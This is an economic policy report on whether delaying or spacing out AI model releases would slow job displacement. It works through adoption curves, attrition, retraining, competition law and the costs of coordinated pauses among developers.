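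Employers can also cut jobs because of models that nobody has released yet. Companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs, but economists and industry leaders are sceptical. SIEPR thinks AI may explain some narrow cuts, while others seem meant to free up money for AI investment or to undo over-hiring during the pandemic. Human resources executives see AI's effect more in merged roles and in vacancies that firms decide not to fill than in layoffs. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who mostly reported no effect on employment in the past three years but expected cuts in the next three.

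A firm can rationally stop hiring before a model is ready. Suppose the support firm spends $6,000 to recruit and train a refund agent, who then brings in $500 a month more than she costs. The firm needs to keep her for a year to recover its money.

| When the firm expects a model to take over her work | Gain or loss from hiring her now | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| In 8 months | −$2,000 | Don't hire |
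| In 12 months | $0 | Could go either way |
| In 18 months | +$3,000 | Hire |

In this example the firm reacts to the release date it expects. If it expects the model in eight months and the developer announces a ten-month delay, hiring makes sense again and the agent gets a job at once, well before the original release date. If the developer misses the date without warning, the firm will already have turned her away. A delay could therefore help beginners sooner than anyone else, but only if employers hear about it in advance and believe it.

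Most expectations are probably vaguer than this. A manager who freezes hiring because "AI will soon do this" isn't waiting for a particular model, so one developer announcing a delay is unlikely to change her mind. A company that lays people off to pay for data centres might not change its plans either, unless the delay made the investment look less worthwhile. And a company that hired too many people in 2021 would cut jobs whatever developers did. Nobody has worked out how many of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI have each of these causes.

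### Who responds, and how fast

The table combines this evidence with a judgement about pass-through, which is firmest for use and little more than a guess for jobs.

| Group | First response to a release | Likely pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Days to weeks | Close to one for use |
| Software firms that already rent models | Weeks | Close to one for use; unclear for jobs, with total employment still growing in 2026 |
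| Freelancers | Months | High for short, simple jobs |
| Large employers, existing staff | No measurable effect in Denmark after two years | Low so far |
| Large employers, new recruits | Possibly from 2024 | Depends on what managers expect |

Programmers and freelancers respond fastest to new releases, but they account for a small part of employment, since more than half of American employees work for firms with at least 250 people. Delaying a typical release in 2023 or 2024 would therefore have changed what these groups did that month, but it would probably have had very little effect on how many people large firms employed.

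That may change as more large employers finish connecting models to their own systems, which moves them from the slow group to the fast one. Pass-through measured in the first years of chatbots is therefore likely to underestimate pass-through in the years ahead.

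## What delaying or spacing out releases does to the rate of job loss

Because pass-through is so uncertain, the simplest approach is to start with the case most favourable to pacing, in which every firm is waiting for the same model, and then relax that assumption.

This report's own example uses Levy Yeyati's curve for the spread of AI. On his fast path, where AI eventually takes over 35% of the economy's work, the rate of job loss peaks at 0.35 × 1.0 ÷ 4, or 8.75% of the workforce a year, about two years and two months after the start. Levy Yeyati doesn't model releases, so the example treats his starting point as the release date of a model that can do whatever part of that 35% firms haven't yet handed to AI.

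### A delay on its own

If the developer holds the model back for 12 months and nothing else changes, the peak arrives after 3.2 years instead of 2.2 and is still 8.75%. The same losses happen a year later, as in the earlier example of the 50 support firms. The economy also gets AI's productivity gains a year later.

Delaying a release doesn't shorten the queue for new jobs either. Suppose the economy can place 26 of every 1,000 workers a year, Levy Yeyati's central value, and nobody gives up looking. For simplicity, suppose also that displaced workers find jobs at once until losses exceed that limit. The queue then grows to 165 people per 1,000 workers a little over four and a half years after the release, whichever year the release happens.

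### Splitting the work between two releases

Now suppose the developer sells a model that can do half of the work and later sells another that can do the rest. The rate of job loss is

0.175 × [*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)]

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of eventual adoption that firms have reached for each half. Each starts at 10% on its own release date and follows the fast curve from there.

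| Gap between the two releases | Peak job loss, % of workforce a year | Longest queue, per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 165 |
| 6 months | 8.6 | 162 |
| 1 year | 8.2 | 153 |
| 2 years | 6.9 | 133 |
| 4 years | 4.7 | 84 |

A six-month gap between releases would be a drastic change from the pace of autumn 2026, yet it lowers the peak rate of job loss by less than 2%. On the fast path, adoption takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, so two waves that start six months apart almost coincide. The gap has to be about as long as a wave to lower the peak much.

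Even with a four-year gap, the peak is well above the 2.6% a year that the economy can place. Getting below that would take four equal releases about four years apart, or 12 years from first to last. Five equal releases a year apart also span four years, but they give a peak of 6.0% because the waves of job losses overlap.

This assumes that firms can't do the second half of the work with the first model, a better scaffold or another company's product. If they can, spacing out the developer's releases won't space out the job losses.

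### If firms prepare during the delay

Employers may use a delay to prepare. The support firm could merge its customer databases and rewrite its refund rules, so that it needs months instead of years to adopt the model after its release. Other firms would do the same, so adoption would be faster and the peak rate of job loss would rise in proportion.

| | Peak job loss, % of workforce a year | Years from the original release date to the peak |
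|---|---|---|
| No delay | 8.75 | 2.2 |
| 12-month delay, no preparation | 8.75 | 3.2 |
| 12-month delay, adoption 25% faster afterwards | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| 12-month delay, adoption twice as fast afterwards | 17.5 | 2.1 |

In the last row, the delay doubles the peak without postponing it. Levy Yeyati considers the same doubling of speed, though for other reasons. At his central capacity, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 11.0% to make up for the extra harm this doubling does to workers, compared with 7.2% for the step from his slow path to his fast one.

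One year of preparation probably wouldn't double the speed across the whole economy, since firms can't test a model on real cases before its release. The 25% row seems more realistic, and there the delay still gains about seven months. But the model may also improve during the delay. If it can do 40% of the economy's work by its release, the peak is 10% with no change in speed.

### When only some firms are waiting

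In practice, a firm adopts a model only once the model is released and the firm is ready to use it, whereas the examples so far assumed that every firm adopts at release. For example, five support firms might be ready at different times, measured in months from the original release date.

| Firm is ready after | Adopts, no delay | Adopts, 12-month delay | Adopts, 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
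| 0 months | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 15 months | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| 18 months | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 36 months | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Average | 18.6 | 21.0 | 26.4 |

The 12-month delay holds up one firm in five, so it delays average adoption by 2.4 months, a pass-through of 0.2. At that rate, the delay of three and a half to five months that Lifland expects from a longer waiting period would push average adoption back by three to four weeks. Only agents at the firm that was ready to adopt benefit, and they keep their jobs for an extra year.

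Pass-through rises with the length of the delay. The 24-month delay affects three firms and moves the average by 7.8 months, a pass-through of about one third. A government that tried a three-month delay and saw no effect on jobs would therefore learn little about what a two-year delay would do.

The longer delay also causes the first four firms to adopt in the same month, instead of at different times over two years, so their agents all look for work at once. A long delay can concentrate job losses rather than spread them out, because firms that are ready to adopt accumulate while they wait.

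Spacing out releases also helps less when pass-through is low. If only a fifth of the work in the second release has to wait for it, a two-year gap lowers the peak only from 8.75% to 8.3%, rather than to 6.9%.

### If models stopped improving altogether

The most drastic version of pacing is to freeze what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate the effect of a freeze, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. In their model, AI's share of all tasks is the share of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by how often people use AI for those tasks. They put these at 14% and 10% in mid-2026, so AI was doing 1.4% of the economy's tasks.

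The table keeps their 2030 usage figures and changes only the share of tasks affected. That share stays at 14% in the fourth row and follows their curve with a 12-month delay in the last row.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
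| AI's share if models had stopped improving in mid-2026 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| AI's share if improvement ran 12 months late | 3.6% | 10.0% | 24.5% |

With a complete freeze, AI's share of tasks in 2030 would be about half of what it would otherwise be in the substantial scenario, and over a quarter in the extreme one. In both scenarios, AI would still do at least four times as much in 2030 as in mid-2026. The freeze matters most in the extreme scenario because improvement drives more of the growth there.

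The last row gives another estimate of pass-through, about 0.4. In all three scenarios, a 12-month delay in AI capabilities sets back AI's share of tasks by only four to five months, because people keep finding uses for the models they have. But this estimate follows from the assumption that use spreads at the same speed whatever the models can do.

These figures are rough, mainly because the 14% measures how much people use AI, not what it can do. It comes from records of the work tasks people used Claude for in late 2025. Using Claude as an assistant counts as half, tasks people rarely used it for count as zero, and other companies' models aren't counted. Korinek and colleagues call the figure conservative. Models already on sale can do more, so a freeze would leave more of each scenario's effect in place. If they could affect 20% of tasks, a freeze would leave two thirds of the effect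 in the substantial scenario and 40% in the extreme one. If they could affect 30%, a freeze would change nothing in the substantial scenario.

A freeze might also save more jobs than its effect on tasks suggests. New models probably persuade some firms to start using AI, so use might spread more slowly without them. Older models may also be more likely to help a worker than to replace one. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does the task alone in 75% of uses in the substantial scenario and 90% in the extreme one, while about half of current use on Claude's chat site looks like that. But a freeze would have to cover every developer in the world, and delaying one company's product falls far short of that.

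### More time for attrition

Attrition would cover only part of the losses in the worked example. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI affects only office and professional jobs, which 62.4% of workers hold. If all the losses fell on these workers, the peak loss of 8.75% of the workforce in a year would be 14% of them. About 7.6% of them normally quit each year, so employers would have to lay off roughly 6.5%.

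With two releases two years apart, job losses peak at 11% of these workers, still well above the normal quit rate. With a four-year gap, the peak is 7.5%, which attrition could just about cover, but only if quits didn't fall as jobs became scarce.

A pure delay helps less, because an employer needs its staff until the model arrives. Suppose the support firm knows that it will cut 80 of its 200 posts in a year's time, and 40 agents leave before then. It could replace them with temporary agents whose contracts end when the model goes live, then lay off 40 permanent agents instead of 80. The temporary agents would also lose their jobs, but they would have known the date when they signed. The firm can do this only if it trusts the release date.

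### More training places

Increasing the capacity to place people in jobs would help workers more than almost any realistic spacing of releases. In the worked example, raising the number of people who can be placed each year by a quarter, from 26 to 33 per 1,000 workers, cuts the longest queue from 165 to 136, about as much as putting two years between the releases. Doubling the number cuts the queue to 65, which is a bigger reduction than a four-year gap achieves. Levy Yeyati similarly finds that, on his slow path, doubling capacity cuts the cost to society of one more job loss at the peak by more than half, to 1.1 years of average earnings.

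Training can help workers in jobs exposed to AI, or at least it did in the recent past. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took federally funded job training in the United States between 2012 and 2023, about 108,000 training spells in all, with similar people who received only help with job search. Workers from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter after training, or nearly $6,000 a year for people who had previously earned around $40,000. Customer service representatives were among the most common trainees from exposed jobs (Harvard Gazette interview, 2025).

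People who trained for other jobs with high AI exposure gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who trained for something more general. In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, so a refund agent would probably gain more by training for a different line of work than by learning to manage refund software.

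The study leaves out anyone who was out of work in any of the six quarters it examined, three before training and three after, so it measures how training affects the pay of people with jobs, not whether it helps people find one. Caseworkers also decide who gets training and may pick the people most likely to succeed, which the study's matching only partly corrects for.

The 2025 version also found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of workers. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations had suggested the reverse, that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce. If Hyman and colleagues are right, training helps more before a wave of layoffs than during one, which is a good reason to use a delay to train people early. However, the federal track for displaced workers generally takes people who have already lost a job or received notice. A refund agent whose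 employer is waiting for a model but hasn't announced layoffs would usually have to get training some other way.

The shortage of training places is a bigger problem. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 3.3 million American workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. If a tenth of them lost their jobs in one year, that would be nearly nine times the number of displaced workers who received federal training in 2024. Some would find work without training, but delaying releases by a few months would not close the gap unless someone also paid for more instructors and courses.

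### Announced and sudden shocks

A delay might also help by warning people. Economists have studied this in trade policy, because governments often announce tariff cuts years before they take effect. *Some Simple Analytics of Trade and Labor Mobility* (Chaudhuri and McLaren, 2007) models an economy with a shrinking industry and a growing one. In the model, changing industry is harder for each worker in some years than in others. A parent may not want to move while a child is finishing school, but may be glad to a year later.

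When the government announces a cut in advance, people who can switch industries easily start leaving the threatened industry at once. With fewer workers left there, pay rises until the cut takes effect and then drops. The new arrivals push down pay in the growing industry. A short delay therefore helps workers in the threatened industry but hurts workers in the growing one.

A long delay aligns the two groups' interests, so the reform can leave all workers better off or all of them worse off. Advance notice tends to help workers when employers in the threatened industry can't easily manage with fewer people, because those employers have to pay more to keep their staff. It tends to hurt when employers in the growing industry have little use for extra workers. Chaudhuri and McLaren conclude that the usual belief that phasing in a reform softens the harm to workers can be "exactly wrong".

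*Delay and dynamics in labor market adjustment* (Artuc, Chaudhuri and McLaren, 2008) puts numbers into this model. In its main case, the economy needs about eight years to get 95% of the way to its new balance. With mid-range assumptions, workers might need decades of notice before they all agreed about a reform. Developers have tried or proposed release delays of months, so the result for short delays is the relevant one.

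A year's notice might help refund agents, as in the model, because the support firm needs them until the AI that handles refunds arrives and might have to offer bonuses to keep them. But many of the agents who left early would look for other office work, where AI is also reducing hiring, and they would compete with the people already there. Few might leave. At the 2.7% a year that Lehr and Restrepo estimate for routine jobs, fewer than three agents in a hundred would move during a year's notice.

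Wages can move before a policy takes full effect. Riker (2024), an economist at the US International Trade Commission, cites research that found this in American wages while tariff cuts were being phased in. But a tariff schedule is set in law, with dates and a list of products, whereas an AI developer can't say which jobs its next model will replace, and a rival may release a similar model sooner.

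The comparison is also weak because these trade models include a cost of switching industries but no unemployment. *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization* (Riker and Swanson, 2016) makes this criticism of the American estimates in *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment*, by Artuc, Chaudhuri and McLaren. That paper puts the average cost of changing industry at more than six times a year's wages, yet finds that everyone gains from freer trade over a lifetime because so many people change industry anyway.

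Karp and Paul's *Labour Adjustment and Gradual Reform* includes unemployment and finds a stronger case for going slowly. In their model, the government protects a declining industry during the transition so that fewer people are out of work at once. They warn that the result is sensitive to their assumptions. Their model is the better guide if AI displaces people faster than employers can hire them. If displaced workers find other jobs fairly easily, the model without unemployment is closer, and advance notice mainly shifts pay from one group of workers to another.

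### Time to pass laws

Delaying a model postpones job cuts only at the firms waiting for it, so legislators gain extra time to prepare only for those cuts. If a developer announces a 12-month delay and one in five firms planning job cuts was waiting for the model, the other four still cut jobs on their original dates, whether or not the law is ready.

What legislators do with the time matters too. Riker and Swanson describe several studies in which policies meant to protect workers slowed their moves to new jobs. In Denmark, unemployment benefits reduced the harm from foreign competition but slowed the shift to other industries, and only half of the eventual shift happened within seven years. In a model of Mexico, high costs of firing workers delayed the benefits of freer trade. In one simulation of Brazil, paying workers to move to growing industries did more good than compensating them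 through retraining, because the payments gave them a reason to leave.

These studies mostly concern factory workers who could move to growing industries, so they are weaker evidence for a clerk whose alternatives are also shrinking. For her, longer benefits may be worthwhile even if they slow her move to a new job. Extending existing benefits is also one of the quicker measures to put in place, as long as the states' old computer systems work better than they did in the pandemic, whereas new training courses need teachers and premises first. A delay of a few months might be long enough to extend benefits but probably not to set up courses.

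## Whether releases can be held back, and what that costs

The examples of delay so far involved only one developer, but the support firm can rent models from several. The effect on jobs therefore depends on when any developer first sells a good enough model.

### How far apart the developers are

The leading developers' models are close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index of capability. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models that scored within 1.5 points of one another, a gap smaller than the index's margin of error of several points. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

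Open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, are a few months behind the frontier. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Ability tested | Tester | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
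| Overall index | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's overall figure rose slightly, but AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025.

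Test scores may also overstate how good open-weight models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

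Suppose Anthropic is the first to have a refund model. OpenAI follows two months later and Google a month after that. Six months after Anthropic, a Chinese developer offers an equivalent that anyone can download. The table shows the effect of a 12-month delay, assuming that any delay in availability delays adoption by one third as long.

| Who waits 12 months | First model the support firm can get | Delay in availability | Delay in adoption |
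|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI's | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The open-weight model | 6 months | 2 months |
| Every developer | Anthropic's | 12 months | 4 months |

The middle row may understate the gain. If the open-weight model makes wrong decisions on 5% of refunds and the closed ones on 3%, the firm would keep its human checkers until a better model was released. Employers who want to replace whole jobs may have to wait even longer. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

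One company's delay could also persuade its rivals to wait. Anthropic is now trying something close to this. Parekh reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the software that detects misuse. The pause began only at the end of November, so it's too early to know whether rivals will follow. Meanwhile, the support firm can rent any model that Anthropic and its rivals already sell.

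### Falling prices

Even if no developer released a more capable model, cheaper models could still spread existing abilities. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents. The cost of a new ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

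Other measures fall more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which shares its title with Lehr and Restrepo's paper, compares the list prices of equally capable models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a similar comparison but gives more weight to heavily used models.

| What is getting cheaper | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest way to reach a given test score | 92% (13-fold) | Roodman and Bye |
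| A given level of capability, weighted by use | 71% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| A given level of capability, at list prices | 40% | Zhu |
| The average price customers pay | 17% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| A model already on sale, at list prices | 7% | Zhu |

The last row matters most for pacing. Developers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, so capability gets cheaper mainly when they release a new one. Half of the price drop that Zhu measured between January 2025 and July 2026 came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models went on sale. An industry-wide delay would therefore hold up price cuts along with new abilities. Exempting cheaper models because they can't do anything new would let through many of the releases that make AI affordable to more firms.

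Prices may not keep falling this fast. Zhu's index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026, and the data don't show a clear fall in the price of a completed task. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices comes from a subsidy.

For AI agents that handle refunds, price matters less than reliability. In the earlier example, the model cost 50 cents a dispute and the human checker $4. A 13-fold price cut would save the firm 46 cents per dispute, but dropping the checker would still save money only if the error rate fell below 4%. Price cuts matter more for long tasks, on which an AI agent may work for hours and cost nearly as much as a person.

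### The Mythos case

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview shows how long one developer can keep an ability scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

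OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April. AISI credits Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, though it doesn't say they were equal. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So a rival had a strong alternative on sale within weeks, while Anthropic's customers waited about two months.

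GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on AISI's tests as closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. If the usual lag of six or seven months holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November, but AISI warns that open-weight developers may not match such a large jump on schedule. Once an open-weight model with those capabilities is released, nobody will be able to withdraw it.

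The restriction was useful because the selected organisations could find and fix flaws in their software within two months, but a refund agent can't learn a new occupation that quickly. The restriction also didn't protect her job during that time, because it covered only one model and Anthropic released another, Claude Opus 4.7, to all its customers on 16 April.

### What an agreement to wait would need

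A delay by every major developer needs competition law to allow it, a way to check that everyone complies, and some arrangement with China.

American competition law is the first obstacle to a coordinated pause. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that if a court treated the pause as a restriction of output, it would be illegal per se, so good intentions would be no defence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern about this inside the leading companies and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators what cooperation the law permits. One solution, also discussed in Lawfare, is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

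Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The more the scheme obliges developers to do, the greater the legal risk.

An agreement to protect jobs would probably be harder to defend than one based on safety. A safety test can show when to stop and when to start again, but no comparable test measures how many jobs a model will eliminate. The agreement's purpose would also be to have customers buy less for a while, which is close to what competition law forbids. If developers instead agreed to raise prices, which Lehr and Restrepo's cautious developer does alone, they would be price-fixing. A law requiring every developer to wait would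 avoid the conflict with competition law.

A release delay is easier to verify than a research slowdown because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. It is harder to tell whether a developer has quietly given a model to a few large customers, or whether a "minor update" is really a new model. Developers would need a shared measure of capability, and judging by Epoch AI's margins of error, existing measures appear too imprecise to settle a dispute over a point or two. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, but their job is to check safety.

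An agreement with China looks furthest away. The White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but in September Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Both governments would have to accept disadvantages. America leads in computing power, and Anthropic itself argues that democracies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. China would stay behind if everyone stopped where they are. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

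Chips give governments some leverage over releases, since AI depends on scarce hardware that they can monitor. Unless China joined, though, a delay would last only until a Chinese developer released a good enough open-weight model. The White House runs a voluntary review of some closed models for hacking risks, but it doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

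The closest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for developers to have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

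Neither account of the Accord covers jobs, prices or release dates. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force. That would make the audits compulsory but would not slow any releases.

### Who gains when everyone waits

Critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly help the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Anthropic already carries out the tests and audits that Amodei wants the government to require. EconoTimes adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up, and that a voluntary pause might prevent stricter laws.

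Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, whereas a company can send away an evaluator it invited. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the staff around them, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at the company. He would prefer the government to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

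Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of trying to capture the regulators, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His November proposals, as Parekh describes them, partly meet Karpf's objection. They would legally require outside testing, with power to block releases, and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, exempting small developers.

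The evidence on prices strengthens the critics' case, because if capability gets cheaper mainly through new releases, a delay that covers every developer protects the income from models already on sale. Amodei himself presents being able to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as a benefit of coordination. Investors don't seem to have expected his plans to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after he announced the company's own delays, though share prices move for many reasons.

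A delay could protect a refund agent's job even if it also enriched Anthropic, so the company's motives don't determine whether pacing works. They matter more for deciding which models are exempt and when the delay ends. A developer has little reason to weigh the agent's wages against a customer's savings, and nobody elected it to do so. This is a good argument for letting a legislature or a regulator decide, and either could also decide to do nothing.

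### What a delay costs

The cost of holding back releases depends on how much AI would have added to output in the meantime. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios give a rough range. In their substantial scenario, a 12-month delay in AI capabilities would mean that AI does 10% of the economy's tasks in 2030 instead of 12%. The table assumes that lost output is proportional to lost tasks and that the American economy produces $30 trillion a year.

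| Scenario | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Share of the gain lost through a 12-month delay | Output lost in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 10% | About $50 billion |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 17% | About $400 billion |
| Extreme | 32.4% | 18% | About $1.8 trillion |

These are the costs of slowing every developer, not of one company delaying a release. They are far lower in the modest scenario, because AI has little effect in it, good or bad.

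In the substantial scenario, AI adds about $2.5 trillion to annual output and leaves about 4 million fewer people in office and professional work, or around $600,000 of extra output for each missing job. In the extreme scenario, the figure is about $450,000. If a delay reduced the extra output and the job losses in the same proportion, each year it preserved a refund agent's $45,000 job would cost the country at least ten times her salary. Letting the technology spread and paying her in full would be much cheaper, if the government could collect the money and get it to her. Anthropic's case for going slowly rests on doubt that governments can do this.

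Delaying only the AI models that can replace whole jobs would lose less output for each job saved than delaying all models. In Levy Yeyati's economic model, a third of all work shifts to AI but productivity may rise only a few percent, so the benefits of slowing down can exceed the lost output. The disagreement is largely about whether AI that replaces many workers also produces much more than they did.

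Delaying a model would mean lower profits for investors and employers and higher prices for customers. Workers outside offices would lose too. In the extreme scenario, AI raises their pay by about a third by 2030, so an electrician would give up some of that rise to protect a refund agent's job. A much smaller group would benefit, mainly people whose employers were waiting for the delayed model.

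The harm from delaying medical advances is harder to estimate. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but that is a hope about the technology, not an estimate of the harm from a later release. If a hypothetical treatment would prevent 600,000 deaths a year, each month of delay in reaching patients would mean 50,000 more deaths. But delaying a model's release may not delay treatments by the same amount, because clinical trials take years regardless of which models are on sale, and a developer can keep using an unreleased model for medical research or share it with selected scientists.

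Slow adoption therefore reduces the harm from a delay as well as its benefits, so anyone who thinks release dates barely affect jobs should also expect a delay to do little harm to employers' customers. The exception is people who use models directly, such as a patient asking about symptoms or someone preparing a court case without a lawyer, because they take up new models within days or weeks, while large employers take years. A broad delay is worst when employers adopt slowly, because it immediately withholds help from individuals but postpones few job losses.

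### A broad delay or a narrow restriction

The alternative is to restrict only the harmful use. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 million a month to its customers, including $3 million to refund desks. The table compares a 12-month delay by every developer with a 12-month rule that a person must decide each disputed refund.

| | Delay by every developer | Rule about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Value withheld from customers | $1.2 billion | At most $36 million, plus savings that older models already provide |
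| Refund desks affected | Those waiting for the new model, perhaps one in five | All of them within the country |
| Other jobs protected | Any that the new model would have replaced | None |
| Main way around it | Open-weight models and developers who don't take part | Moving the work abroad |

Developers can't easily apply such a rule themselves. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model because its developer can often recognise attempted hacking. But a request to assess a refund looks the same whether the answer goes to a human agent who decides or to software that has replaced her. Only the employer knows where the answer goes, so the restriction has to apply to the employer.

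A broad delay has an advantage if AI starts to replace many kinds of office work at once. Legislators would then need separate rules for hundreds of occupations, and would probably write them too late or for the wrong jobs. Delaying a model would cover all those occupations without anyone having to list them. But that situation resembles the extreme scenario, in which a year's delay costs the most and developers would have the strongest commercial reasons to break an agreement.
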